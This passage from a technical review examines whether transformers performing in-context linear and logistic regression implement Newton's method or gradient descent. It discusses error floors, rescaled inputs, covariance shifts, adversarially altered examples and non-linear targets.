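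Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms, but an approximate version of Newton's method would also stop improving at some error level. Suppose each layer squares the missing fraction but also adds an error of 0.0001. Starting from 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.25, 0.063, 0.0040 and 0.00012, and then stays at about 0.0001. The squared error is then about 10⁻⁸, the level that Liu and colleagues measured. Gradient descent with imprecise steps would also level off, but at a higher error on the flat axes, because it corrects errors there more slowly.

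The floor does limit the claim about rates, since a Newton-like rate can only describe the range above it.

### Multiplication, incentives and training noise

Fu and colleagues attribute the flattening of late layers to training, which gives the model little incentive to be precise. Unavoidable error on short prompts weakens that incentive further. Liu and colleagues' problems have no such error, since 20 examples always determine five weights. Their models reached a much lower error than the 0.0006 of Garg and colleagues' transformer, which fits the incentive explanation, although their problems also had fewer dimensions. Something else must explain why their error did not fall further.

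One possible explanation for the limited precision is that softmax attention has difficulty multiplying. Liu and colleagues broke gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: copying entries between positions, applying a linear map, and multiplying entries together. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to a squared error of 10⁻⁸. On multiplication, even an eight-layer model reached only 10⁻⁶, and making the models wider or adding attention heads helped little.

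They also proved that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot exactly square its inputs. The proof doesn't show how accurately several layers with feed-forward parts could approximate a product, so it doesn't establish the level of the floor.

Liu and colleagues then tried architectures that compute polynomials and can therefore multiply exactly. Their main example, BaseConv, multiplies a linear function of the input by a convolution, which mixes information across positions. With weights set by hand, it ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But when they trained it on regression in the usual way, it did as badly as the transformers. Since removing softmax did not fix the problem, part of it lies in training.

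They traced that part to the random batches of problems used for each update. Near convergence, the differences between batches can be larger than the average gradient, and the updates then stop making progress. This makes the "little incentive" explanation more specific. Further precision would still bring a small benefit, but noise hides it.

Their remedy adjusts the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agree, and averages successive updates. They also gave the models the easier task of outputting the gradient, given a regression problem and a current estimate of the weights. Three-layer versions of BaseConv and linear attention learned this to an error of about 10⁻¹³. When Liu and colleagues applied the models repeatedly, subtracting a multiple of the output from the estimate each time, the final error was about 100,000 times lower than that of their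 largest transformer.

The training target was the gradient itself, and an external loop carried out the iteration, so this success does not show that a network trained only on final answers discovers gradient descent. Liu and colleagues also trained models to perform up to four steps in one pass, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. They could not train deeper models stably without layer normalisation, but adding it to the small models made their error more than 1,000 times worse.

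### Rescaled labels and inputs

To test generality, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer and then changed the size of the hidden weights, which changes the size of the labels but not the range of the eigenvalues of S. With labels ten times larger, any of the iterative methods compared so far would make errors ten times larger, so its squared error would rise by a factor of 100, whereas the transformer's rose by a factor of 10⁸.

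This is strong evidence against exact execution of Newton's method, and equally of gradient descent, conjugate gradient and GD++. It doesn't count against a Newton-like rate, because the number of iterations depends on S and not on the size of the labels. Softmax and layer normalisation may be responsible, since their outputs don't scale in proportion to their inputs.

Among the polynomial architectures, BaseConv, applied repeatedly, had an increase in error 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. Linear attention did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged. Linear attention had learned the gradient very accurately on its training distribution but had not learned a general rule.

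Giannou and colleagues found a related failure in linear attention models trained on final answers. They kept the examples fixed and varied one coordinate of the new input. For any fixed weight vector, the prediction should then follow a straight line. The Newton-like predictions described earlier held only between −14.9 and 14.9, a range that covered at least 99 per cent of training values, and departed from that line outside it. These models have no attention mask, so the new input enters the same sums as the examples, which may explain why an extreme value distorts the prediction. With layer normalisation, a five-layer model did better than models with seven, ten or 12 layers outside the range, but not inside it.

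### New covariances

Changing the eigenvalues of S tests the Newton account more directly. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that a stack of layers with separate weights can perform perfectly on its training distribution but fail after a tiny change in the covariance. Their theorem concerns linear attention that updates only the labels, so each layer takes one gradient step.

For example, suppose S is always s times the identity, and training uses 12 values of s, with eleven between 1 and 2 and one equal to 10. A 12-layer network can set each layer's step size to 1/s for a different one of these values. On every training prompt, one layer then removes the entire error, so the training loss is zero.

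A prompt with s = 8 lies inside the training range, and a single step of size 1/8 would solve it. But each of the eleven layers tuned to small values at least triples the size of the error, and the last layer only cuts it to a fifth, so the final error is more than 35,000 times the starting error. If one prompt in a billion were of this kind, the average squared error would exceed that of always predicting zero. In the theorem, the loss on such prompts grows at least ninefold with each added layer.

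Sharing weights across layers prevents this failure if, in every direction, some training prompts have eigenvalues close to the upper limit. A shared step size that overshoots on those prompts would do so at every layer, so training has to keep it small enough. A step that is stable for the largest eigenvalue is also stable for all smaller ones. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best shared-weight model then works on almost any mixture of eigenvalues in the range. However, it converges more slowly, because repeating one small step is plain gradient descent.

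Their experiments used the same ten-dimensional setup as their depth tests. They trained on two, five or nine values of the covariance scale s, spaced evenly between 1 and 8, then tested on values up to 0.5 away. The models with shared weights were more robust in every case, and the gap was largest with two training values. As the number of training values rose, the effect of the shift on the shared-weight models fell to almost nothing.

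These models could not transform their inputs, so none of them could run Newton's method. Their results therefore don't count against a Newton-like rate or exact execution of the method in a GPT-2-style network. They do show that even zero training error is poor evidence that a stack of separate layers contains a general solver.

Fu and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same distribution, so their ill-conditioned experiment doesn't rule out that the network is tuned to the covariance eigenvalues used in training, 100 and 1. A useful test would change these to, say, 30 and 3 without retraining the model. Newton's method would need fewer iterations on the new prompts because they are better conditioned, but a network tuned to the original eigenvalues might do worse.

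### Prompts designed to mislead the model

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) changed individual examples to make a model output a wrong number they had chosen. They used the GPT-2-style setup of Garg and colleagues, with 40 examples in 20 dimensions. If two models run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should also work on the other.

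This kind of attack is easy to calculate for OLS. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of the labels, where label yⱼ has weight xⱼᵀS⁻¹x. If this weight is 0.1, the attacker can raise the prediction by 2 by adding 20 to the label. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can also force any output from a one-layer linear transformer by replacing one example.

Attacks designed for that linear transformer failed to transfer to the GPT-2-style models, which were vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Attacks also transferred poorly between the GPT-2-style models and OLS, though better from OLS to the transformers than in reverse. Anwar and colleagues conclude that transformers work differently from both gradient descent and OLS outside the training distribution.

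The result counts against exact execution, but poor transfer has more than one possible cause. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, a label's weight in the OLS prediction is typically about 0.16, so moving the prediction by the size of a typical label requires changing one label by about six times that size. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that transformers mishandle such large labels regardless of which algorithm they approximate on ordinary prompts.

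Attacks on the inputs are also harder to interpret because they change S. If an attacker makes one input ten times its usual length, κ rises from about 34 to about 600, and Newton's method started from a multiple of S needs about eight more iterations. A network that ran a fixed number of iterations would then disagree with OLS even if it executed each one correctly. The comparison included only two classical methods, OLS and a single gradient step, so it does not show how an unfinished Newton iteration would respond. Attacks on labels are a cleaner test because they leave S and the number of iterations needed unchanged.

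Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks on one transformer worked on another. The attacks transferred readily between small models but poorly between larger ones that differed only in their random seed, even though the larger models had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. Training may therefore produce different algorithms even when the architecture and data are fixed. The larger models could still converge at the same rate on ordinary prompts, because methods that respond differently to unusual prompts can converge equally fast.

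Adversarial training, which includes manipulated prompts in the training data, made the GPT-2-style models much more robust. Models trained against changes to a few examples also resisted changes to more. OLS cannot resist these attacks, because its prediction shifts in proportion to the change in any label. A transformer that does resist them must be doing something other than running Newton's method to convergence on all the examples.

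### Non-linear targets

Fu and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer measurements on labels produced by a small neural network with random weights:

y = a·ReLU(Wx + v) + b.

With this target, the transformer's error again fell superlinearly across layers, and the number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth. When tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, replaced ReLU, the first five layers showed no such progress, and only the next few converged exponentially faster than gradient descent.

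In both experiments, the transformer's predictions resembled gradient descent's much less than in linear regression. Fu and colleagues suggest that many different networks can fit the same examples, so the transformer and gradient descent may arrive at different solutions. If so, matching a layer to its closest gradient descent step is less informative, because the two sequences are not approaching the same solution.

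Gradient descent was also the only reference algorithm in these experiments. The Newton–Schulz iteration has no direct counterpart because the labels no longer come from a linear system with a fixed S, and the curvature of the error changes as the estimated network changes. The experiments support fast improvement across layers on a wider range of tasks, but they provide no evidence that it comes from Newton's method. They also provide no evidence against a Newton-like rate in linear regression.

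### Logistic regression: Newton's method by construction

In logistic regression, each label is −1 or 1, and the aim is to find a weight vector w that separates the two classes. Giannou and colleagues studied the loss

f(w) = average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (μ/2)|w|²,

where the last term keeps w finite. Its second derivatives form a matrix H that depends on w. Newton's method has to invert a new H at every step, whereas least squares has only one matrix to invert.

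Giannou and colleagues proved that a transformer with linear attention and ReLU feed-forward parts can approximate this. Within each Newton step, the feed-forward parts estimate how strongly each example contributes to H. Attention then multiplies the matrices, and Newton–Schulz iterations invert H. Further layers calculate a step size and update w.

One full Newton step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k is the number of inner iterations. If μ is 0.1 and no input has norm above 1, H has a condition number of at most 3.5. For an error of 0.01 per step, the paper's formula then gives about 27 layers per Newton step. The required width grows steeply as the permitted error shrinks. This result concerns what a transformer can represent and doesn't establish what training produces.

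They also trained transformers to output the solution that Newton's method finds, using 26 examples in five dimensions. The trained models reached a low loss in fewer layers than Newton's method, which they plotted at 13 layers per step. A construction that needed fewer layers per step would make Newton's method look faster. The models were trained on the final solution, which any convergent method would reach because the loss has a single minimum. The experiment shows that the construction uses more layers than a trained model needs, but it doesn't show what the trained model computes in its layers.

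### Logistic regression: a first-order rule found by training

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, reached a different algorithm by starting from softmax attention. They used the closely related exponential loss, the average of exp(−w·zᵢ) with zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by the current loss before each step:

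w ← w + α Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w·zⱼ).

Because the weights pᵢ are a softmax, one attention head can compute this update exactly, giving one step per layer. The softmax performs the division that this algorithm requires, whereas in least squares it makes the products difficult to compute.

That part of the work also concerns representation. Zhang and Cao then proved that, under their assumptions, training a single softmax layer to match one ordinary gradient step, without the division by the loss, still leads to a normalised step.

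The layer cannot avoid the division, so training compensated by multiplying the step size by approximately exp(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of each input coordinate. In high dimensions, this factor is close to the usual loss at a random starting point, so the learned step nearly equals the target on typical training prompts. The two rules differ noticeably only when the layer runs repeatedly and the loss falls, because ordinary gradient steps then become very small while normalised ones keep their size.

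When Zhang and Cao applied the trained layer repeatedly, its estimates stayed close to those of normalised gradient descent and were better than those of ordinary gradient descent. This held for normal, Laplace and uniform inputs with new random covariances, a wider shift than training had covered. The layer's simple form and shared weights probably help, as they do in Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem.

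They also trained models with 5, 10 and 20 repetitions of a layer from scratch, using the true direction of w as the target. The learned matrices of the 20-repetition model closely matched the pattern of the normalised gradient step. The proof does not cover this case, but this experiment is more relevant here because the training target did not specify an algorithm.

The two studies are compatible, because Giannou and colleagues show that a transformer can implement Newton's method, while Zhang and Cao show that training can produce a first-order rule. Zhang and Cao's models contain only attention, share one set of weights and reserve a place for the weight vector, so a full GPT-2-style network might learn something else. The softmax models they trained took one gradient step per layer, which weakens the expectation that a second-order method would carry over from linear regression to related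 problems. This is not evidence against a Newton-like rate or exact execution of Newton's method in linear regression itself.
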